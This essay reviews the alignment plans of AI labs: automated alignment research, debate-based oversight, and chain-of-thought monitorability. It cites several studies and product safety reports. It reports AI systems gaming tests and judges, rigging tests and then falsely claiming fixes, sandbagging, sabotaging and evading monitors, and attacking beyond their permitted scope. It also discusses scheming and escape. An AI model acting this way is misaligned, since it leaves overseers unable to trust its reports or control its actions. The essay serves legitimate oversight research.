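The best evidence for the companies' position comes from an August 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known faults in a model. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

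For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small openly available model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions it never saw. It could read the other agents' results before trying again. The scoring penalized any method that improved one benchmark but neglected another, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

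The agents succeeded on all ten faults. Models trained with their highest-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not known about. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke the relevant fault, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

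Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a relevant paper. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

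The comparison favors the agents, as the study acknowledges. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The results do show that agents can search through many possible fixes faster and more cheaply than people can. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

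A smaller experiment more closely resembled the step from Agent N to Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. The improved model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but it chose them to do well on this kind of audit, so the score is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't measure.

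Chen and colleagues do not claim to have answered Bowkis and colleagues. They chose this work partly because they could measure a fix's success with benchmarks instead of open-ended human judgement. They warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further RL. They also expect that some faults will appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment slow and could leave alignment research behind capabilities research.

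Some of their findings even support the criticism, because the agents tended to settle on the same approach to a given fault. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Some agreement was inevitable, since the agents shared a literature survey and could read each other's results. But anyone who counted all these methods as separate discoveries in a safety assessment would make the mistake in the worked example.

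The monitoring has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a confirmed cheat. But the monitor that approved the agents' code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, so they may share any blind spots the agents have.

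### Where the agents failed

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of work that Chen and colleagues left out. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control those characters. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles the data it is suited to. An agent could not look up the findings because the papers were not yet public.

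An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for the conference on each of two questions. It had six days for each question, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem without help. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But they gave up on good ideas after small, badly designed tests. One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

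An agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, had no success, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be especially serious in a safety assessment, where an agent might try six ways of detecting scheming, find nothing, and declare the model safe.

The agents also combined evidence badly. They asked several AI reviewing tools for comments, and one tool was much more lenient than the rest. Both agents gave its favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The other AI reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than rethinking the research.

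These results weaken any claim that current agents can take over open-ended research, but they do not confirm the worry about undetected errors. The reviewers saw the flaws, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and few people who check AI-made alignment research will be so well prepared. The AI reviewers may not make up for this, because both papers were bad and nobody can tell whether those reviewers recognise bad research or simply reject everything.

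Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that the software around the first model caused them. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The study is best read as evidence about mid-2026 agents, and a company that now has better ones could respond by repeating the test.

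### Leike's reply

Leike concedes that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite devoting much of its work on scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight) to them. But he doesn't think this blocks the plan, because researchers can turn much of alignment into something measurable. For example, they can score a model's behaviour in automated audits or count how often an AI attacker defeats a safeguard. For other areas, they could write a marking scheme and improve it until it becomes hard to cheat. The study by Chen and colleagues, published seven months later, supports him on this point.

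When agents can't judge which research is worth doing, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the results, and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would expose lucky results, but not a false assumption shared by every repetition. Filtering requires somebody to recognise good research, which is the ability in doubt. Leike also says his team spends very little time on decisions about research taste. That may be true, but a few hours spent deciding whether the evidence is sufficient could matter more than months of programming.

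Leike's better argument is that the plan requires an AI researcher of human level, whose work human researchers could read and understand because it would be in their own field. When a commenter raised shared errors, Leike agreed they were a concern, but replied that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time and could correct the errors they found. He also thought that most of the small judgements in a research project didn't matter much. This is a reasonable answer for the early rounds if people do evaluate the important results and can find the errors, and both conditions can be tested.

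In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a researcher in the field rejects the view that current models' alignment is already "good enough" for them to take over alignment research, and points to dishonesty and reward hacking as unsolved problems.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith anticipated much of Bowkis and colleagues' argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He accepts that evaluation could fail even when AI systems aren't scheming, and that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than research in other fields. To address this, he proposes automating the work in the right order.

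Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some projects aim only to improve a number. Others resemble normal science, where people interpret experiments and test predictions, and he thinks humanity has a good record of judging such work. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little except think and argue, and they often fail to agree. He would automate the experimental parts of alignment first. Large numbers of AIs could then study how to detect scheming and how to help people evaluate difficult arguments, and the results would make it safer to automate the conceptual parts.

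Carlsmith also points out that people judge research partly by how its author works. Scientists trust a paper more if they know that the colleague who wrote it is careful and honest. Before relying on an AI system for tasks they can't check, developers could look for similar evidence by studying its behaviour on tasks they can check and examining what happens inside the model. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Carlsmith accepts that this is the difficult question, but he thinks experiments can make progress on it.

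The two sides come closest to agreeing on the final safety assessment. Carlsmith says that combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is at least partly conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues call this task one of the most dangerous to get wrong. They differ mainly over how much of it people can do themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that human researchers can do the conceptual work needed to build the first trustworthy AI researcher without much help from AI. If he is right, a company could give agents a lot of experimental work and have humans do the assessment. If there is too much evidence for people to assess, or it is too strange, his proposed order fails before it reaches the most important part.

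Carlsmith also worries that human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up if AI speeds up capabilities research. That is a good reason to try automating alignment research, but urgency doesn't make a safety assessment more accurate. A company that accepts his argument still has to show that its reviewers can find the errors.

### Planting errors to see who finds them

Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that could refute much of their own criticism. One team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. The criticism would be much weaker if the second team reliably caught the serious errors without knowing where they were or how many to expect. Because the team could catch every error by rejecting every paper, it would also have to avoid rejecting too much sound work.

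The test would need two kinds of error. Some studies should contain mistakes in their design, code or conclusions. Others should be correct individually but share a false assumption, so that the error appears only when somebody combines them. Reviewers should get the same amount of material and time as they would before a real release, because a team that can check ten papers in a month may not be able to check a thousand.

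Even a perfect score on a hundred planted errors would leave some doubt, because a team that misses 3 per cent of errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all. Planted errors may also differ from the errors that agents make naturally. A useful second test would give agents research questions whose answers experts already know, and have reviewers who don't know the answers judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues have shown how to obtain suitable questions. The original authors could then show what ordinary reviewers had missed.

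The companies are best placed to run these tests, since they have the strongest agents and use them every day. Outsiders can first demand that the companies publish the results before they rely on AI-made research for a safety decision. The companies should say how many errors they planted and of what kinds, how many the reviewers found, how long the reviewers had, and whether the AI system helping the reviewers was a copy of the one that did the research. They could withhold details of any error that would help an attacker.

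Second, outsiders can demand that each risk report state which safety conclusions rest on AI-made work that no person has checked. This already matters. Leike wrote in January that Claude was producing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour. He said Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment was automated auditing, in which one model questions another and a third grades the conversation.

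A company should disclose how its staff checked the research done by AI agents, but only for work that would change a conclusion about safety if it were wrong. No company could have a person check every line of code or every conversation, and a demand for that would be easy to dismiss. For each safety conclusion, the company could name the person or team responsible and say whether they repeated the experiment, inspected a sample, or only read the agent's summary. It should also list any assumption that several of the studies share. A company whose staff have checked all the important work could answer in a sentence, and an outside reviewer could pick a few conclusions and ask to see the records.

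## Google DeepMind's plan to have AI help people judge AI

Google DeepMind's alignment plan depends on amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard that a person's feedback on an AI output should be as good as if that person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision.

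### What the plan assumes about progress

Shah and colleagues make five assumptions about how AI will develop. They expect current methods to keep producing more capable systems, and they see no fundamental obstacle that would stop those systems at human level. They find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, and that AI could then speed up its own development by doing the research. They also assume that AI won't suddenly become much more capable as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

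Amplified oversight is necessary because AI may surpass people, and supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens. Gradual progress makes supervision more manageable, because the company can test its methods on each new system and fix what fails before building a much more capable one. But gradual progress can still be fast. If AI speeds up research, a gap that would have taken years to open could open in months.

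Amplified oversight addresses only misalignment caused by rewarding a model for the wrong thing. A model can also learn a wrong goal from correct rewards and act on it in situations that training didn't cover. Google DeepMind hopes to prevent this by training models on a wider range of situations. Somebody still has to judge the model's behaviour in each of them, so a failure of oversight would weaken this training too.

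### How a debate works

The company plans to focus on debate, a form of amplified oversight that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge decides which is right. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes contracts thousands of pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but they could quickly judge a complaint about a few lines. A debate might go like this:

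1. A client wants a contract that it can leave at any time without paying. The first AI writes one and claims that it meets this condition.
2. The second AI, the critic, earns a reward if it convinces the judge that the claim is false. It quotes clause 812, which charges a fee for leaving in the first year.
3. The first AI replies that clause 40 cancels all fees.
4. The critic quotes a definition that limits clause 40 to fees for late payment.
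5. The judge reads the three passages and decides that the critic is right. The critic earns the reward, and training makes the first AI less likely to produce such a contract again.

The judge has read three passages instead of thousands of pages, and the reduction in reading grows quickly with the size of the argument. If every claim rests on five smaller claims, and this continues for ten levels, there are almost ten million claims at the bottom. A debate follows a single path down to one of them. Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with limited time can settle a huge class of problems this way, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

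Debate rewards honesty only if lying is harder than exposing a lie. One reason to expect this is that a liar has to defend every false step the critic might attack, while the critic needs to expose only one. Shah and colleagues call this condition a key requirement and say that whether it holds is a major focus of current work.

A dishonest debater can exploit the debate format by changing its claims to suit the argument. For example, it might say that clause 40 covers all fees when the argument is about clause 812, and say the opposite when the argument is about something else. Researchers have proposed preventing this with cross-examination, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask it whether clause 40 covers all fees. The opponent loses reward if it contradicts that answer.

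### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The other debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but it can challenge only one claim, and a random pick has a 1 in 100 chance of being the false one. The judge can't reject every argument with 100 steps, because some long arguments are sound. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has already come up in experiments.

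*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair. One AI, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator wins if the prover can't show that any of its probabilities are wrong, so it never has to find the flaw in the prover's argument.

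In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all of them, and we assume for simplicity that they are independent, its chance of being true is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The estimator has then cast serious doubt on the conclusion without identifying a false claim. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't show that any particular 99 per cent is unreasonable.

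By the same arithmetic, the repair also makes the method reject some true claims. Suppose the argument is sound and each claim in it should get a probability of 99.9 per cent, which would give the conclusion a 90 per cent chance. If the estimator assigns each claim 99 per cent instead, the conclusion's chance falls to 37 per cent. The method therefore accepts a true claim only if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. A programmer might provide one by running many tests, so that doubts about any single test have little effect on the case for the program.

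Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but a method that rejected too many true claims would be of little use. The proof doesn't show how many of the claims that matter in alignment research have stable arguments. It also assumes that people answer the smallest questions correctly. The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. Irving, who helped invent debate, also co-wrote the warning by Bowkis and colleagues about connected evidence.

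### How much weaker the judge can be

A more basic criticism is that debate is meant for judges much weaker than the systems they oversee, and there is little evidence that it works for such judges. The company is assuming that if debate works when the gap in ability is small, it will also work when the gap is large.

Shah and colleagues accept that this gap is difficult to study. Researchers can hide information from the judge, but that reproduces only a gap in knowledge, and a future AI may also be better than people at reasoning and persuasion. They can use a weaker AI model as the judge, but it may be unable to follow the arguments, or its weaknesses may differ from a person's. In a 2024 study, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

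The company's best evidence came in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version of the training, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, it also saw a critique from a copy of the model rewarded for making the solution lose. In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

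Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods.

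However, the gap in ability was small. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems by itself, only 8 percentage points less than the model it helped to train. The debate also needed careful balancing. When the researchers put no word limit on critiques, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. They think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

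Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had fewer than fifty words for its verdict. The critic began inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. When the first AI could reply to the critic, accuracy rose nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. This is evidence that more debate can partly make up for a weaker judge, although the replies contained accusations and words in capital letters as well as mathematics.

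Debate can sometimes work across a much larger gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger AI models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for its answer and nobody argues back. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

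| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
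| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. It did not help two other judges that were much closer in ability to their debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

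These results count against a simple version of the criticism, in which debate stops working once the gap is large enough, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The tasks also suit debate, because a critic can show a judge the exact input that breaks a program, whereas a critic of a safety assessment may not have such clear evidence.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. AI models played four games in which an overseer faced a system trying to defeat it. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A player's chance of winning against an opponent rated higher by some gap is:

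1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points lower than its opponent should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues took a model's general rating from a public leaderboard, worked out how skill in each game rose with that rating, and estimated the overseer's chances against a system 400 points stronger. They let the overseer work in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, if that improved its chances.

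| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate overstates its advantage over the other games, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. By that estimate, debate had lost nearly all its value at a gap of 400 points. More hopefully, stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, because one debater always argues for the truth and extra skill helps both sides. The estimates come from lines fitted to older models, which the researchers had only told to act as adversaries.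 They are therefore a reason to measure the effect of the gap, not a prediction for Google DeepMind's systems.

### When the judge is a person

The plan keeps people involved in oversight, and people may do better or worse than AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one statement instead.

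People started out below chance, so tossing a coin after the debate would also have raised their accuracy, to 50 per cent. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to rule out that their final accuracy was no better than chance. Combining several people's votes worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but that would still be a poor record for people approving the work of a dangerous system.

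People also respond to the way debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy. The researchers gave the trick to the correct side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. On average, it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

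Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also never tested debates in which both sides used tricks, where the effects might have cancelled out. But training rewards whatever wins debates, so a debater that practised against human judges could find more effective tricks than these. An honest opponent would then have to explain the tricks to the judge as well as argue about the facts.

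### How Google DeepMind answers

Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have shown that debate works for superhuman AI. Shah and colleagues call their approach "a roadmap rather than a solution", and Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between people and superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure from the gap they studied. The company also plans for the possibility that alignment fails, and Fortune (2026) reports that it acknowledged in its follow-up roadmap in June that the alignment problem may never be fully solved.

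The plan's second line of defence limits the harm a misaligned model can do. It is valuable but not fully independent of the first. Under the 2025 plan, a monitor that uses little compute checks a model's actions and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to stronger monitors, which may also use amplified oversight. If debate fails on hard cases, some of the monitoring could fail on the same cases. Access controls and sandboxes avoid this problem because they can block an action without anyone judging the reasons for it.

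The company's most direct reply is that debate may never need to work across a large gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues suggest that each generation of models could judge the next, much as Flash Lite judged a slightly stronger model. This fits the assumption of gradual progress, but every step has to succeed. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that ten steps would all succeed would be about 60 per cent. Engels and colleagues found that dividing the job into stages helped in games that favoured the overseer, but that a single step was best in games that favoured its opponent.

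A chain of AI judges also relies on the models judging well. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges gained little or nothing.

Kenton and colleagues have a better answer to the weak results elsewhere, which is that the other recent experiments described here used models that nobody had trained to debate. In their own study, the main benefit appeared during training, when the critic stopped the model from learning to fool the judge. Experiments with untrained debaters may therefore understate the method's benefit. But training also taught critics to exploit the judge, so the company needs to test trained debaters with human judges before it can claim the same benefit with them.

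### A test against experts

The criticism would be much weaker if non-experts with AI help could match experts on hard judgement tasks. Researchers should pre-register the test by publishing its design and standard for success before they collect data. They could choose questions that experts can answer reliably after long study but non-experts can't, such as whether the evidence in a research paper supports its conclusion. One group of non-experts would judge answers alone, another would hear from a single AI, and a third would watch a debate. Experts would judge the same answers without AI help.

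The AI systems should be trained to win debates, and one of them should defend a wrong answer in every debate. Otherwise non-experts could match the experts by trusting a capable AI. The researchers might count the method as successful if the debate group's accuracy came within 5 percentage points of the experts'. If both groups were right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly 500 independent judgements from each would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 5 points either way.

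Even a successful test wouldn't show whether debate works with superhuman AI, because the researchers need experts who know the right answers. Repeating the test with weaker and weaker judges could give them some evidence. If debate kept helping as much while the gap between judge and AI widened, the company would have some reason to rely on it slightly beyond the tested range. If the benefit shrank towards zero, as in Engels and colleagues' estimates, the company would know roughly where to stop relying on debate.

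Outsiders can therefore demand two figures from Google DeepMind: the largest gap in ability at which it has shown that debate works, and the gap at which it intends to rely on debate. The published plan leaves the second figure unclear. It defines amplified oversight as a way to judge superhuman AI, but focuses on systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults and leaves much more capable ones for later.

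The company should say how it measured each gap, for which kind of task, and whether the judge was a person or an AI. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest measuring how well the critic and the judge can each recognise wrong answers, because the difference in how many problems they could solve did not predict when debate would help. None of these figures would much help an attacker or a competitor. If the second gap is larger than the first, the company should either explain what other evidence it will use to approve a model or delay approval until it has tested debate at that gap.

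## Relying on the model's written reasoning

When a model cheats on a coding task, its final answer may look like an honest one, but its chain of thought often reveals the cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives two examples from tasks that no model could complete honestly. In one, the model wrote that the trick it was considering was "arguably cheating". In the other, the model rigged the tests without mentioning it in its reasoning and told the user that it had made the fix.

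OpenAI's plan depends on models behaving like the first one. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI said that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions. The company uses this method to catch reward hacking and to monitor the agents it uses internally, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In November 2026, OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

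The key assumption is that future models will keep writing down what a monitor needs to know, in a form the monitor can follow. The reasoning can leave out steps the monitor already knows, such as 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. But if a model leaves out the step in which it decides to cheat, the monitor may have no other clue.

### How the reasoning can lose its value

Models write out their reasoning because doing so helps them reach answers that training rewards. The benefit to overseers is a lucky side effect, and several ordinary engineering decisions could end it.

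The best-known danger is a grader that reads the model's reasoning and lowers the reward when the reasoning mentions a hack. The model can then raise its reward by no longer hacking or by hacking without mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn. Guan and colleagues deliberately put this kind of pressure on some models, and their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. They also warn that rewarding short reasoning may remove useful information, that larger models may need to write less, and that new designs may not reason in text at all.

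OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined several of these causes. Better pre-training and some changes to architecture (the model's internal design) made models more capable when they did not write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could make them better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

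OpenAI therefore accepts much of the criticism but disagrees with its critics about what follows from it. If a company relies on a safeguard that it expects to weaken, critics want it to measure the safeguard and state in advance when it would be too weak to rely on.

### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues score how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating:

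monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 855 of the 900 honest ones, multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flagged runs by tossing a coin would score 0.25.

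Simple accuracy would be a poor substitute. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 900 of the 1,000 runs correctly, or 90 per cent, but score 0 × 1 = 0 on this measure. The score also stays the same if a new model cheats less often and the monitor still tells the two kinds of run apart equally well, so researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates.

Two monitors can have the same score even though one misses much more cheating. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest runs scores 0.72. One that catches 75 per cent and clears 96 per cent also scores 0.72, but it misses two and a half times as much cheating. For a dangerous model, a company would usually accept the first monitor's extra false alarms in order to catch more cheating, and it should publish both rates along with the score.

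The researchers also need to know what the model really did. In some tests, they give the model impossible tasks, where a pass proves that it cheated. In others, they use mathematics problems with only a few known solutions and check whether the monitor can see the model using one of them. In a third group, they change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor notices the effect.

This third method can overstate a monitor's detection rate, as an example adapted from the paper shows. A model that is guessing picks answer D 25 times in 100. After a hint that D is correct, it follows the hint 80 times and guesses the other 20 times, so it picks D 85 times. From those totals, the researchers can be sure only that the hint caused at least 60 of the 85 answers, so a monitor that flags 60 gets a perfect detection score. The hint actually caused 80, so the monitor could have missed 20.

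The scores in the December 2025 paper were fairly reassuring. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, longer reasoning generally helped, and RL at the scale then in use had not reduced monitorability much. Monitors did much better when they saw only the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and final answers. The clearest failures came from tasks where a model only had to claim falsely that it had finished, probably because such a simple lie needs no written planning.

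In April 2026, Guan and colleagues corrected the method. They had run each prompt 30 times with a change and 30 times without it, and chance differences had sometimes looked like real effects. One apparent fall in monitorability during a training run was this kind of noise. The revised method uses some of the runs to decide whether there is an effect and the others to score the monitor. OpenAI recalculated the results for several older models. It must do this after every such change if anyone is to follow the trend.

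### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models were surprisingly bad at following instructions to change how they reasoned. It called this good news, because such models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that monitorability was lower than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating.

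Monitorability also fell when monitors saw all the evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text, which it took to mean that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

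Over the same period, misaligned outcomes on OpenAI's internal computer-use test fell from 18.8 per cent for Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. But the UK AI Security Institute tested the models in simulated cybersecurity tasks and found that Astra was much more likely to attack targets outside its permitted scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports these results and OpenAI's figures for control over reasoning.

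| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions to change its written reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Misaligned outcomes in computer use (OpenAI) | Not compared | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completes a simulated attack outside its permitted scope (UK AI Security Institute) | 0%, in fewer runs | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row is the most dramatic, but it measures monitorability only indirectly. According to a summary of the November study in the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping detection in some of OpenAI's experiments. In the institute's tests, Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task before going beyond them, and it did so in its reasoning, where a monitor could have read it. Clearer instructions about what was out of scope also greatly reduced the attacks.

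The trend has continued with OpenAI's next model. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring

A model can misbehave less often and also be harder to catch when it does. The share of runs in which it misbehaves unnoticed is:

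rate of misbehaviour × share that the monitor misses

Suppose a monitor missed 10 per cent of Sol's misaligned outcomes and 50 per cent of Astra's. At the rates from the computer-use test, Sol would misbehave unnoticed in 1.9 per cent of runs and Astra in 1.7 per cent. Astra would misbehave unnoticed less often than Sol as long as the monitor's miss rate for Astra was less than about five and a half times its miss rate for Sol.

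For someone who wants an AI system to book travel or tidy a spreadsheet, the lower rate of misbehaviour is probably the more important result. But the calculation assumes that we know how often the model misbehaves and that we are worried about ordinary mistakes. A scheming model could misbehave in almost no tests, and the monitor would matter most in the one run that the tests did not include.

Weaker monitoring can also make a model's behaviour look better than it is. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flagging system depended on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because it missed more of Astra's bad runs. A system that went from catching 80 per cent of bad runs to 40 per cent would halve the flags with no change in behaviour. Tests that check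 what the model did to the files or accounts avoid this problem.

Better behaviour makes monitorability harder to measure because it leaves fewer misaligned outcomes on which to test a monitor. In 1,000 runs, there would be 188 such outcomes at Sol's rate but only 34 at Astra's. If the monitor caught about 80 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way for Sol and 13 for Astra. Guan and colleagues hope that tests of harmless behaviour, such as which theorem a model used, can partly make up for the shortage of misaligned cases.

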